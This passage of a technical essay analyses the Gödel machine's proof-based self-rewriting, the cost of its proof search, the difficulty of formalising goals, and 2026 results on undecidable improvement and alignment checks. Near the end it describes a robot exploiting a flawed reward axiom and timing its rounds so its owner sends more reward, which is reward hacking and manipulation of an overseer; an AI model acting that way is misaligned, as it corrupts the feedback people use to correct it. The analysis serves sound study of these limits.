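To prove the theorem, Schmidhuber infers that switching is better from A's proof that it is, and he justifies this step by assuming that A is consistent. Zhang and colleagues, who carry the theorem over to their own self-improving program, keep the assumption and write that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison". But a consistent theory can have false theorems. The argument that follows applies textbook logic to this question, and neither paper makes it.

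Consistency is enough to rule out false target theorems when a finite calculation settles the comparison, provided that A contains Q, a very weak fragment of arithmetic. For example, if the axioms fix the lifetime, give the environment finitely many possible reactions with known fractions as probabilities, and make every reward a whole number, a computer could in principle calculate both utilities and compare them. The Open Logic Project's *Σ1 completeness* shows that Q proves every true Σ1 sentence. A Σ1 sentence states that some number passes a test that a computer can complete in finitely many steps. "This program halts" is one, because it states that the program finishes after some number of steps. Since A contains Q, it proves the correct result of every finite calculation. If it also proved a false comparison of two calculable utilities, it would be inconsistent.

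Some utilities are numbers that a computer can only approximate ever more closely. Here too, consistency prevents harmful switches, provided A proves how quickly the approximations converge. If waiting were better, a close enough approximation would show it after finitely many steps, and A would prove that too, contradicting any proof that switching is better. But no approximation can confirm an exact tie, so a consistent A could prove that switching is better when it is only equal, and the machine would make a pointless change. The relaxed version does not have this gap, because "at least as good" is true in a tie.

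Even with unlimited time and memory, a machine with consistent axioms can make a very bad choice. Suppose it receives an offer at step 100 and never again. If it accepts, it will do nothing but search for a contradiction in arithmetic, earning 1,000 when it finds one and nothing until then. If it declines, it will earn 100 over the rest of its life. Let A describe this offer correctly but also contain the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, which, as explained earlier, can be added to arithmetic without producing a contradiction. A then proves that the search will succeed, and therefore that accepting is worth 1,000 and declining only 100. The machine accepts, searches for ever and earns nothing, so the conclusion of Theorem 4.1 is false here even though its assumptions hold.

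With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the same A would do no damage, because a finite calculation can determine whether the search succeeds in time. For an unlimited lifetime, the optimality theorem needs the stronger assumption that the target theorems A proves are true, which is soundness restricted to one form of sentence.

Logicians cannot confirm by logic alone that a Gödel machine's axioms describe the world correctly. Suppose an environment axiom states that a certain valve never sticks, but the real valve does. The axiom is consistent with arithmetic and could have been true. The machine may prove that a rewrite relying on the valve is better, and the rewrite may still cause a disaster. Such an axiom set A is unsound, but finding that out requires observing the valve.

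Observations can also contradict the axioms. Suppose the axioms guarantee that a valve never sticks and that reports about it are true, and state2theorem then enters an input in the proof that reports the valve stuck. The machine can now derive a contradiction, which in standard logic implies every sentence, including a target theorem for any switchprog. A proof technique that exploited the contradiction could get a useless or destructive rewrite past check(). Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these conflicts. An axiom that gives the valve a 99.9 per cent chance of working does not contradict a report that it has stuck, so the report does not make everything provable, though the percentage can still be wrong.

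### Bias-optimal proof search

The theorem sets no minimum speed for the proof searcher. Schmidhuber therefore supplies an initial searcher, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), with its own speed guarantee. BIOPS applies Levin search to proof techniques.

BIOPS starts from a weight P(w) for every technique w. This is the "bias" in its name, a statement in advance of which techniques deserve more time. If the programming language has K instructions and w consists of l(w) of them, a simple choice is

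P(w) = K^(−l(w)).

Each technique marks its own end, which keeps the sum of all the weights at 1 or less. BIOPS then works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i it does the following for every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i):

1. It runs w until w halts, makes an error or has used 2^i · P(w) steps.
2. It undoes whatever w wrote in the scratch storage, which takes about as long as the run itself at most.

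Only a successful call to check() interrupts this routine.

Because the weights add up to at most 1, the runs in phase i take at most 2^i steps in total, and all the phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1). A technique that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase where 2^i · P(w) reaches t. The search therefore ends after at most about 4t/P(w) steps, or 2t/P(w) if t/P(w) is a power of 2, not counting the time spent on undoing. Schmidhuber calls a searcher bias-optimal if it finds any solution that can run within the total search time multiplied by the solution's weight. BIOPS comes within a small factor of this.

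Schmidhuber's formal guarantee, Theorem 5.1, is that if some technique w proves a statement of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, no matter when it starts, then BIOPS needs at most O(f(k)) steps. The start time matters because a technique may read inputs that change during the machine's life, and so may produce different proofs at different times. The O() notation leaves out the factor 1/P(w), which Schmidhuber can treat as a constant because it does not depend on k.

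A small example shows the size of this constant. Suppose a language has 16 instructions and a technique is 10 instructions long, which gives the technique a weight of 16^(−10) = 2^(−40). If it needs about a million steps, or roughly 2^20, BIOPS gives it enough time in phase 60, and by the end of that phase BIOPS may have used about 2^61 steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 73 years. A technique of 20 instructions with the same running time would take about 2^101 steps, or 80 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 73 years to 27 days, but adding three instructions to the technique would more than cancel the gain.

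A 10-instruction program is very short, and a proof about the future behaviour of a whole computer is likely to need something longer.

Schmidhuber criticises such constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods, but argues that a Gödel machine can remove its own. Its utility function counts every step, so a rewrite that makes the searcher a thousand times faster can be provably worthwhile, even though O() notation ignores constant factors. After such a rewrite, he argues, the limits of O()-optimality need not matter. He is right about the later search, but the original searcher has to find the first rewrite at its original speed. In the example, a machine with a 50-year lifetime may well reach the end of it before its 10-instruction technique gets enough running time.

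After a first success the search can become much faster, if the rewrite leaves the searcher in place. BIOPS can then use another of Schmidhuber's methods, the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which stores each successful technique. OOPS spends half its time on new techniques that begin with the most recent stored one, and half on fresh techniques, which may still call stored ones as subprograms. Suppose the next theorem needs the same 10 instructions followed by three more, and again about a million steps. Starting from nothing, BIOPS might take 2^73 steps, or about 300,000 years. With the first 10 instructions already stored, only the last three lower the technique's weight, and about 2^34 steps, or 17 seconds, may be enough. If the next proof has nothing in common with the last, Schmidhuber's result for OOPS still limits the search to at most eight times the bias-optimal time.

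Reuse cannot help with the first theorem, so the designers have to supply the head start. They can choose weights that favour promising techniques, or add useful theorems to A so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch. If one added theorem shortens the necessary technique from 20 instructions to 10, the search falls from about 2^101 steps to about 2^61, a reduction by a factor of about a trillion. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add in practice.

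## What has to be put in formal language before the machine starts

Adding theorems to A only saves the searcher time. The axioms matter more because they determine what the searcher can prove. Schmidhuber sorts the axioms into six groups, and the designers have to write all six before the first cycle.

### The six groups

The hardware axioms specify how each part of the memory, apart from the input, changes from one cycle to the next. For a Turing machine they amount to its look-up table. For an ordinary processor they cover storage, registers and the instruction pointer. Schmidhuber's example is a 64-bit machine that keeps its instruction pointer in bits 1 to 64. With ∧ for "and", and string2num for the function that reads a string of bits as a number, the axiom is

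(∀t ∀n) [ n < 2^64 − 1 ∧ n > 0 ∧ t > 1 ∧ t < T ∧ string2num(s[1:64](t)) = n ∧ s[65](t) = 0 ] → string2num(s[1:64](t+1)) = n + 1.

In words, the pointer rises by one each cycle unless it has reached its maximum or bit 65 signals a jump to another address. Further axioms have to cover jumps, overflow, the first cycle and the effect of every instruction. Writing them all takes a long time but can be finished, because the chip's designers have already described it exactly.

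The reward axioms put numbers on what happens to the machine. They give the cost of each computing step, the physical cost of outputs such as motor commands, and the value of certain inputs, such as the signal that a robot has bumped into something. They also define how all this adds up over a life. In Schmidhuber's example, bits 17 and 18 change only through inputs from outside, and an input of 11 is worth 3:

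(∀t₁ ∀t₂) [ t₁ < t₂ ∧ t₁ ≥ 1 ∧ t₂ ≤ T ∧ s[17:18](t₂) = 11 ] → R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3.

Here R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between the two cycles. The designers need similar axioms for 00, 01 and 10, because otherwise the theory does not determine the total whenever one of those arrives.

The environment axioms restrict how the surroundings respond to the machine's outputs. The loosest axioms place the environment in a set M of probability distributions, which may contain all the computable ones. The strictest make every input predictable. The Markovian case falls between these, with the current input always identifying the state of the environment, as the board does in noughts and crosses.

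The fourth group contains the standard axioms of arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and string manipulation, most of which come from textbooks. Together with the hardware and environment axioms, these allow proofs about future inputs. In Schmidhuber's sample theorem, if certain bits have certain values at cycle t₁, then for every distribution in M there is a cycle within the next 15,597 at which input bits 17 to 22 will be 011011 with a probability above 998/1000.

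The initial-state axioms are the self-description discussed earlier. The last group defines the utility function u, which need not be the expected sum of rewards. Schmidhuber mentions worst-case performance and reward per time interval as alternatives. He calls u "user-defined" in his 2009 account, so the machine does not work out a goal for itself. The design in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts changes on statistical evidence instead of proof, but someone still has to specify the objective that the evidence is about.

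### Whether everything relevant can be formalised

Schmidhuber sees no fundamental difficulty in any of this. He writes that designers can axiomatise any abstract hardware model and any formal scheme for producing rewards. He says prior assumptions about the environment are also "perfectly formalizable", because "otherwise we could not write scientific papers about them". He answers the worry that the real world may not be computable by arguing that a proof about uncomputable things is still a finite string of symbols. Physicists, for example, reason about the real numbers from axioms that a program can list, even though no program can compute most real numbers.

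The reply about uncomputable things is sound. The argument from scientific papers works for the assumptions he has in mind, such as Markovian environments, because mathematicians defined those exactly. It does not extend to everything scientists write about, because scientists who write about fear, friendship or noise nuisance usually explain these concepts in ordinary language and measure them with questionnaires.

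Schmidhuber's claim covers only what is needed to prove things about the machine's past and future states. The alphabet he proposes has symbols for logic, arithmetic, probability and any stretch of the machine's memory at any cycle, but none for objects outside the machine. A theory written in this alphabet can represent a wall only as a pattern of inputs, unless the designers add a symbol for walls and axioms that connect it to the inputs.

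### A robot that needs gasoline

Some goals need hardly anything beyond that alphabet. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that receives a reward of 1/t for proving or refuting Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, in time t. Arithmetic already defines "even", "sum" and "prime".

Another of his examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of gasoline an hour and searches a partly unknown environment for hidden depots with limited supplies. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which is at most 100 years and shorter if it runs out of fuel or "falls off a cliff etc." The table lists what the axioms would have to contain to allow proofs about each of these things, assuming a clock speed of a billion cycles a second.

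| Term | What the axioms have to supply |
|---|---|
| an hour | 3.6 trillion cycles |
| a litre in the tank | which input bits carry the fuel gauge, which reading means a litre, and how far the gauge can be wrong |
| a litre an hour | how fast the fuel runs down at rest, and how much faster under each motor command |
| a hidden depot | where depots may be and with what probability, which inputs accompany refuelling, and how much a depot holds |
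| a cliff | which motor commands, after which inputs, end in a fall, and with what probability |
| death | no reward in any cycle after a fall or an empty tank |
| 100 years | a lifetime T of at most about 3.2 × 10^18 cycles |
| reward in proportion to lifetime | the same positive reward for every cycle alive |
| "etc." | a list of all the other ways to die |

Most of these rows are only laborious. If input bits 20 to 27 hold the gauge reading, the axiom for an empty tank could be

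(∀t₁ ∀t₂) [ t₁ < t₂ ∧ string2num(s[20:27](t₁)) = 0 ] → r(t₂) = 0.

However, this axiom describes the gauge reading, not the actual fuel level. If the gauge shows zero with half a litre left, the theory implies that the robot has stopped earning reward while it is still driving, and the next reward contradicts the axioms. The last row is worse because the designers can list fire, flood and theft, but they have no formula for "etc."

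As a shortcut, Schmidhuber axiomatises the environment with the Speed Prior, a probability distribution he devised that gives low probability to reactions that are hard to compute. The axioms then need not mention cliffs, because the robot can learn about steep drops from its inputs. But it cannot learn by falling off a cliff, because it has only one life.

*Can Machines Design?* (Hein and Condat, 2018) outlines a Gödel machine that designs products. One group of its axioms describes everyday concepts such as "automobile", for example by listing a motor and wheels among its parts. Other groups describe the modelling language and operations such as combining components into a system. A ride-on lawnmower also has a motor and wheels, so the list would have to be much longer to single out cars. Hein and Condat built no prototype, and they call the reliance on a formal language a basic limitation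 of their design.

### "Do not frighten the neighbours"

Suppose the robot's owner adds a requirement that any human helper would understand: do not frighten the neighbours. The outline of an axiom is easy to write. With two new symbols and a penalty of 5, it might be

(∀n ∀t) [ Neighbour(n) ∧ Frightens(n, t) ] → c(t) = 5,

where c(t) is a cost that the designers subtract from the reward in cycle t.

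The owner can settle part of this by stipulating, for example, that a neighbour is anyone whose registered address is within 100 metres. The figure of 5 sets how much extra life for the robot would offset a moment of fear. She can choose that number too, though she might find it hard to explain why it should be 5 and not 50.

"Frightens" has no formula yet, because nobody has defined being frightened in terms of input bits or anything else the theory has symbols for. The owner could substitute something measurable, such as a scream above 80 decibels or a person running away from the robot. This would count children shrieking with delight as frightened and miss an elderly man who now stays indoors out of fear. We can recognise these mistakes only because we already have the ordinary concept, which the axioms lack.

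Several other steps depend on that missing definition. The axioms would have to connect fear to the robot's inputs, so that a proof could establish from the camera image that someone is afraid. They would also have to give the probability that an action causes fear, which presumably differs between a slow approach across the lawn at noon and the same approach at three in the morning. They would also have to distinguish fear caused by the robot from fear caused by a passing dog, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the robot had stayed at home. Probability theory has methods for such comparisons, but they can't be applied until fear is defined as a variable.

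The owner could add the symbol "Frightens" with no axioms except the one that states the penalty. The machine would run, but it could not prove when the penalty applies, so it could not prove that a rewrite was an improvement if the only benefit was to avoid frightening the neighbours.

### Changing the axioms and the goal later

A switchprog can overwrite the axioms like any other code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the protection of the axioms is "evaluative", meaning that the axioms survive only as long as the machine finds no proof in favour of changing them. They argue that anyone who wants an unconditional guarantee must enforce it from outside the program, for instance with hardware that the program cannot write to.

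As with any other rewrite, the machine can change its axioms only if its present theory proves that the change gives higher utility, as measured by the present u. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine replaces or supplements its axioms with theorems that follow from them, to gain speed. Suppose a result about fuel takes 40,000 steps to derive and most useful proofs depend on it. Once it is an axiom, a single get-axiom instruction supplies it. The enlarged theory proves the same sentences as the old one, but sooner. If the machine also discards some of the old axioms, the theory may prove fewer.

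In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) infer that the machine may only replace axioms with theorems derivable from the original ones, so that it never leaves the deductive reach of its starting theory. This turns Schmidhuber's example into a rule, but a target theorem concerns the utility of installing new axioms, whether or not they are true. Suppose the old axioms put the robot's consumption between 1.00 and 1.04 litres an hour, depending on temperature in a complicated way. A switchprog could replace them with the false but simple axiom that consumption is always 1.04. The old theory would have to prove that the computing time saved outweighs a few unnecessary trips to a depot. Hegelich and colleagues are right that only the old theory can justify the change.

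Schmidhuber also lets the machine change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. Suppose that for one week the robot's survival depends only on fuel. It might prove that maximising the fuel in its tank leads to the same decisions as maximising its expected lifetime, with far less computing, and adopt the simpler goal for that week.

Concern for the neighbours could also enter through a rewrite of the utility function. A robot that values only its own lifetime would adopt a penalty for frightening people if it could prove that frightened people tend to have robots switched off. But the best rewrite by the old utility function would drop the penalty once frightening people no longer put the robot at risk. The proof would also need axioms about frightened people, which nobody could write. A teacher can supply theorems through specially marked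 inputs, but even these have to be sentences in the existing formal vocabulary.

### Learning what the designers did not foresee

The designers can still leave much unspecified. If M contains every computable probability distribution over inputs, the initial theory already allows for regularities that nobody foresaw.

Suppose that depots in the robot's district usually stand beside red posts. No axiom mentions posts or the colour red. But in one of the environments in M, fuel turns up nine times out of ten after a certain pattern of camera bits, and in another it does so one time in ten. Let the first environment start with a thousandth of the weight of the second. Each time the pattern leads to fuel, the odds in favour of the first rise by a factor of nine, so after five finds in a row they are about 59 to 1. The machine can now reason about where to look for fuel without a symbol for a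 post.

This calculation used starting weights, which M alone does not supply. If the axioms specify only that the true distribution is in M, a theorem about it has to hold for every member of M, as Schmidhuber's sample theorem does. If M contains all computable environments, no rewrite that changes the robot's outputs could meet that standard, because some environment in M fits everything observed so far and then penalises whatever the new code does differently. (Leike and Hutter's finding that every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments is closely related.) So the designers also have to choose a weighting, such as the Speed Prior, and their choice can affect which rewrites the machine accepts.

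A very wide class of environments is also hard to compute with. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, observe that AIXI, which averages over all computable environments, would compute forever and never act. A Gödel machine avoids this because its present solver keeps acting while the machine searches for a proof. Schmidhuber adds that the Speed Prior allows a computable method to make near-optimal predictions.

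A target theorem compares expected utilities, but in some cases these are undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent whose hypotheses include all computable functions. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, under assumptions that de Blanc says include perhaps one "not-so-plausible" one. Roughly, a short program can describe an enormous reward, so the possible rewards grow faster than their weights shrink, and the average does not converge. The robot does not have this problem, because 100 years of life at a fixed rate of reward sets an upper limit.

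Bas Steunebrink, who worked on implementing the Gödel machine, doubted that designers could meet these demands. He told the Future of Life Institute that they can't accurately describe the environment in all its complexity or foresee which environments an agent will encounter. A wide M partly addresses his objection, since it includes environments the designers did not foresee. But the less the axioms assume, the less the machine can prove about any particular plan. To get many useful theorems, designers have to make stronger assumptions, which are more likely to be false.

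This kind of learning also does not change the goal. The robot may find out which of its movements come before a scream, but whether a scream is bad depends on the utility function u.

### Letting people send the reward

The designers can also leave part of the goal unformalised, because r(t) is an input that a person can send. The owner can then apply the concept "frighten" herself without defining it, as people normally do. She sends 11 when she is satisfied and 00 when a neighbour has complained, and the axioms only have to give the value of each signal.

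A target theorem compares the future after a rewrite with the future without it, so its proof has to establish what signals a person would send the machine in each case. The environment axioms therefore have to cover that person's behaviour. If they consist only of a broad class M and a weighting, the machine has little besides her past signals to base its predictions on.

The machine's proofs will be about the signals, which can differ from what its designer meant. Schmidhuber's own reward axiom shows how easily this happens. He explains it as adding 3 whenever an input equals 11, but the formula adds 3 for every cycle in which bits 17 and 18 hold 11. In his design, the input changes only after a program requests a new one. If the two bits belong to that input, a single 11 keeps earning 3 per cycle until a program requests another input.

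With 1,000 cycles left and an owner who is satisfied half the time, a robot that keeps requesting inputs can expect a total reward of about 1,500. A robot that stops requesting them once it has received an 11 gets 3,000. If no signal is worth more than 11, no other behaviour can earn more. Under the relaxed target theorem, the proof for switching to this behaviour needs the reward axiom and the rule about requests, but nothing about the owner or the neighbours. It is likely to be much shorter than a proof that some change of behaviour would please the owner.

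Schmidhuber meant the formula only as an illustration, and designers could fix it by counting just the newly requested inputs. As Zhang and colleagues note, the program cannot rewrite the reward stream, which comes from outside. But the robot could still influence the owner's judgement, because its actions affect what she knows. If it does its rounds while she is away, she may hear fewer complaints and send 11 more often. A proof that this raises the expected reward would be enough for the program to rewrite itself to work that way.

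Hein and Condat recall that systems engineering distinguishes verification, which checks whether a design satisfies its requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements were right. Proving a target theorem is verification. An owner who writes a formal goal has to validate it before the machine starts. If she sends rewards instead, she can correct the machine throughout its life, but only through signals whose values the designers fixed in advance.

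## Improvements that are real but cannot be proved

Some rewrites would raise a Gödel machine's utility but cannot be proved to do so, even though its formal language can state that they would. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine ignores such rewrites. He attributes the missing proofs to incompleteness, two general theorems about programs, and lack of time.

### Why a proof may be missing

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if the axiom system A is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove some true sentences, including some that compare utilities. A faster computer or more running time would not help, because no proof exists. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem.

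Rice's theorem, from 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as "outputs 1 when given 0", rather than properties of their code, such as its length. If some programs have a property of what programs compute and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. For some programs, therefore, a sound theory can neither prove nor disprove that the program has the property. If the theory could do one or the other for every program, a search through its proofs would always find the answer, and that search would be the procedure that Rice's theorem rules out.

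Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem implies that some tasks have no fastest program. For any computable margin chosen in advance, there is a task for which every program has another that is faster by at least that margin on all but finitely many inputs. In 1971 Blum showed that no general method can turn a given program for such a task into one of these much faster programs. If a Gödel machine had such a task, a better program than its current one would always exist, but there would be no guarantee of a proof that let the machine switch to it.

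A proof may also exist but take BIOPS far longer to find than the machine will live.

Schmidhuber concedes that only trivial improvements may be provably useful, in the strict sense of "trivial" used in Rice's theorem. He replies that the theorem's infinite domains are irrelevant to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in its life. This reply is reasonable, but he concedes too much. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, it is easy to prove that the program "print 1" prints 1. A Gödel machine needs a proof about only two programs, its own and the one the switchprog would install. Its utility function also counts computing steps, so two programs that compute the same function at different speeds can differ in utility, and Rice's theorem does not cover that difference.

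### A check that the machine cannot drop

Suppose the machine runs forever, and a cautious designer makes it spend a tenth of its cycles looking for a contradiction in A. Continuing the search would reduce its total reward by 10 units, while finding a contradiction would add 1,000, whenever that happened. This example ignores other rewrites.

If A is consistent, the check never finds anything, and a switchprog that deletes it gains 10 units. If A is inconsistent, the check eventually succeeds, and deleting it loses at least 990. The target theorem for deleting the check is therefore true exactly when A is consistent. This argument is short enough to formalise in A, so if A could prove the target theorem, it could also prove Con(A), which is impossible if A is consistent. A machine with consistent axioms therefore keeps the useless check for ever. The relaxed target theorem makes no difference,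 because keeping the check and deleting it never tie.

If the machine has a finite lifetime, only contradictions that the check can reach in time matter. Suppose the machine runs for 2^60 cycles, about 37 years at a billion cycles a second, and the check goes through all strings in order of length, taking l² steps for a string of l bits. A tenth of the cycles is enough to check every string of up to 44 bits. Whether any of these strings proves 0 = 1 is a finite calculation, so if A is consistent, it proves that none of them does. The most direct proof records the check step by step in about 10^17 lines, so writing it would take the machine at least as long as running the check.

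A proof that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction can be much shorter than the work of checking every possible proof. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 studied the sentence "no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols". For a broad class of theories, the shortest proof of this sentence in the theory itself has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number, and Pudlák showed that its length is at most polynomial in n. In 1987 he narrowed the range to between n/(log n)² and n, up to constant factors. Checking every possible proof of n bits means going through about 2^n strings.

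This changes with a better check, such as a program that writes proofs, as the Gödel machine's proof techniques do. Such a program can produce a derivation with about as many symbols as it has steps, so in 10^17 steps it could find a contradiction 10^17 symbols long. Ignoring constants, Pudlák's bounds imply that a proof excluding every contradiction of that length has between about 10^13 and 10^17 symbols. Writing it could use up the time that dropping the check was meant to save. The machine only has to exclude the contradictions that this check would reach, which might be easier, but no general result guarantees a shorter proof.

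### Whether people can do better

Schmidhuber answers that people share these limits. If a rewrite's utility has no proof, he writes, "then humans cannot do much either". He concludes, more strongly, that if there is no provably good way to rewrite the initial software, humans will not find one.

This is correct as a claim about proofs from A. But the designer of the consistency check can delete it herself. She chose the axioms because she believed them, so she also believes that they are consistent. If she is right, the machine gains 10 units that it could never have gained under its own rule. She could also add Con(A) as an axiom and let the machine delete the check, though a check on the enlarged theory would raise the same problem.

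People often act without proof. Mathematicians use set theory although nobody has proved it consistent from weaker assumptions. Banks rely on encryption that is safe only if factoring large numbers is hard, which is a conjecture. Doctors prescribe drugs on the evidence of trials.

Relying on unproved assumptions sometimes fails. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms on which Gottlob Frege had based his account of arithmetic. The designers of SIKE, an encryption scheme that had reached the fourth round of a US government selection process, assumed that the underlying mathematical problem was hard. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke a version of the scheme in about an hour on a single processor core. A Gödel machine with sound axioms would never have rewritten itself because of either mistake, but it would also have made no use of unproved conjectures that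 turned out to be true.

Schmidhuber's design leaves some room for unproved ideas. The initial solver can act on guesses, since only rewrites need proofs, and designers can include a conjecture among the axioms. But they have to think of the conjecture themselves, and a false one is hard to remove. A person can abandon a conjecture because it has come to look doubtful, while the machine drops an axiom only after proving that dropping it would increase expected utility.

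Schmidhuber says that nobody knows whether humans are probabilistic Gödel machines, but that they had better be. He adds that people seem to handle uncertainty differently from standard logic and probability. If they do, the lack of a proof in the axiom system A is weak evidence about what people can find out.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

In 2026, four papers applied limits of this kind to self-improving AI systems in general. Two are labelled as preprints, and the other two show no sign of peer review.

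Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study automatic gates. A gate V is a program that always halts and answers 1 (yes) or 0 (no) to the proposal to replace program p with program q. Their score is very simple: J(p) is 1 if p, given the input 0, halts and outputs 1, and otherwise J(p) is 0. They want the gate to be

- sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p);
- complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

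No program that always approves or rejects a proposed change can serve as a gate that approves every improvement and nothing else. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose a higher output is better. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program q that obtains its own code, runs the gate on the pair (p, q), and outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects. If the gate approves q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement on p; if the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and the gate has missed an improvement.

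For a fixed p this comes close to restating Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof also shows how to construct a program that the gate gets wrong, and they extend it to an apparently easier task. A searcher receives the code of a generator that proposes a list of candidates, and must return one improvement if the list contains any. Every such searcher fails on some generator. That generator proposes one candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and fills the rest of the list with copies of p. Letting the gate toss coins does not help either. If such a gate always halted and was wrong at most one time in three, a deterministic program could run it on every sequence of coin tosses, take the majority answer, and never be wrong.

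A gate that accepts a change only when a sound theory proves it is an improvement, like the Gödel machine's, accepts no false improvements and therefore misses some true ones. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many. By going through the theory's proofs, a computer can list every pair of programs (p, q) for which the gate would accept replacing p with q. No computer can list every pair in which q truly improves on p, because p may score 0 by never halting, and running p for any finite time does not establish that. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, adding them to the first list would give the second, which is impossible.

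The consistency check gives one example of a pair of programs where the improvement is real but A cannot prove it. Suppose p searches for a contradiction in A and outputs 1 if it finds one, while q outputs 1 immediately. Then q improves on p exactly when A is consistent. Adding an axiom that settles this pair would still leave infinitely many other pairs whose improvements cannot be proved.

Soundness and completeness are compatible once the gate sets limits that it can compute. If the score counts only what happens within T steps, and the generator gets a fixed time to make a fixed number of proposals, a searcher can simply try them all. The guarantee then covers the limited score, which can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows this. Here it is for ten tasks:

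| Round | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved too slowly to count | Tasks given up | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that uses the limited score approves every step, while one that requires a sound proof about the true score rejects them all. The proof requirement makes the machine miss improvements, but it also protects the machine from these steps.

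The theorems do not depend on any weakness of present AI systems, and Moser and colleagues stress that the theorems describe worst cases. Useful gates can exist for restricted kinds of programs. A computer has also checked the proofs of the three main theorems in the proof language Lean, so they are unlikely to contain an error.

### Whether a property survives a rewrite

A designer may care less about improvement than about keeping a property that the system already has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, treats this as a question about a fixed computable rule Φ that turns every program x into a successor Φ(x). Let P be a property of what a program computes, such as "answers every input". The main theorem on self-modification concerns the set

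PRESERVE = { x : x has P if and only if Φ(x) has P }.

The function Φ maps each program to its successor. A program keeps its status under Φ if it and its successor both have property P or both lack it. No procedure can decide which programs do this, given three assumptions: programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function; a program that never answers anything lacks P, and so does its successor; and at least one program with P has a successor without it. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping status under Φ, so the novelty lies in the choice of property.

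Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell, for a program already known to have P, whether its successor will have it. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, P is "answers every input", and Φ keeps a program's answer to the input 0 and removes all the others. Every program that has P therefore loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is right about all of them. PRESERVE is undecidable in this example only because no algorithm can tell in general which programs have P.

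The inference does hold for other rules. Let P be the property "outputs 0 when given 0", and suppose that the successor, when given 0, first runs the old program on input 1 and then outputs 0. Even if the old program is known to have P, the successor has P only if the old program halts on input 1, and whether it halts is undecidable in general.

The paper's broader conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, is also too strong. Suppose a rule changes a program in any computable way and then adds a step that reduces every output above 5 to 5. The property "never outputs more than 5" holds after every such rewrite, and the proof is one line long. The theorem's assumptions don't cover this case, but designers can choose such rewrites so that the property can be proved.

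Gumbau Mezquita also considers finite machines, which Rice's theorem does not cover. One can check a single finite system by going through all its states, though this may take far too long. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the sentences that hold in every finite structure, so no procedure can certify safety for all possible finite hardware at once. A Gödel machine's hardware axioms describe one computer, so the obstacle to answering questions about that computer alone is the amount of computation required.

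### What rewriting can reach and what it cannot add

A self-modifying program may be able to turn into a better program but never do so because its acceptance rule rejects the necessary rewrites. Zhang and colleagues prove in a preprint that a suitable self-improving program can reach any program through a finite series of rewrites, including programs that rewrite themselves differently. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything. The program steps through all possible contents of its data storage until it holds the code of the desired program, then outputs that code as its successor. They note that a stricter evaluator limits which series the system actually follows.

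A companion theorem applies Rice's theorem directly to show that no evaluator can decide, for every program, whether it reaches a given level of performance. The reachability result is the new part, and it is easy to overrate. A Gödel machine's switchprog can likewise write any program that fits in memory, but switchprog runs only after a proof. If the axioms are weak, the machine may keep running its initial program, p(1), forever, even though switchprog could write any of the others.

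*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that, under any acceptance rule, self-modification does not enlarge the range of problems a system can solve in principle with given resources. A fixed program with the same resources could simulate every rewrite and then give the final version's answers. So a Gödel machine cannot turn itself into a program that decides whether any given program halts, unless its inputs supply the answers. Lu notes that this does not limit practical improvement. The result does not account for speed, and a solver that runs a thousand times faster can be very valuable to a machine with a limited lifetime.

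Lu's other results concern how a learner can tell when it no longer needs its teacher. In one example, the teacher uses a hidden rule that adds up certain of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose the rule uses the last two digits. If the learner queries 3, 5 and 6, it receives the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same three answers, but the two rules give different answers for 1. If the learner queries 1 instead of 6, only one rule fits, and the learner can prove that it will be right about every number from then on.

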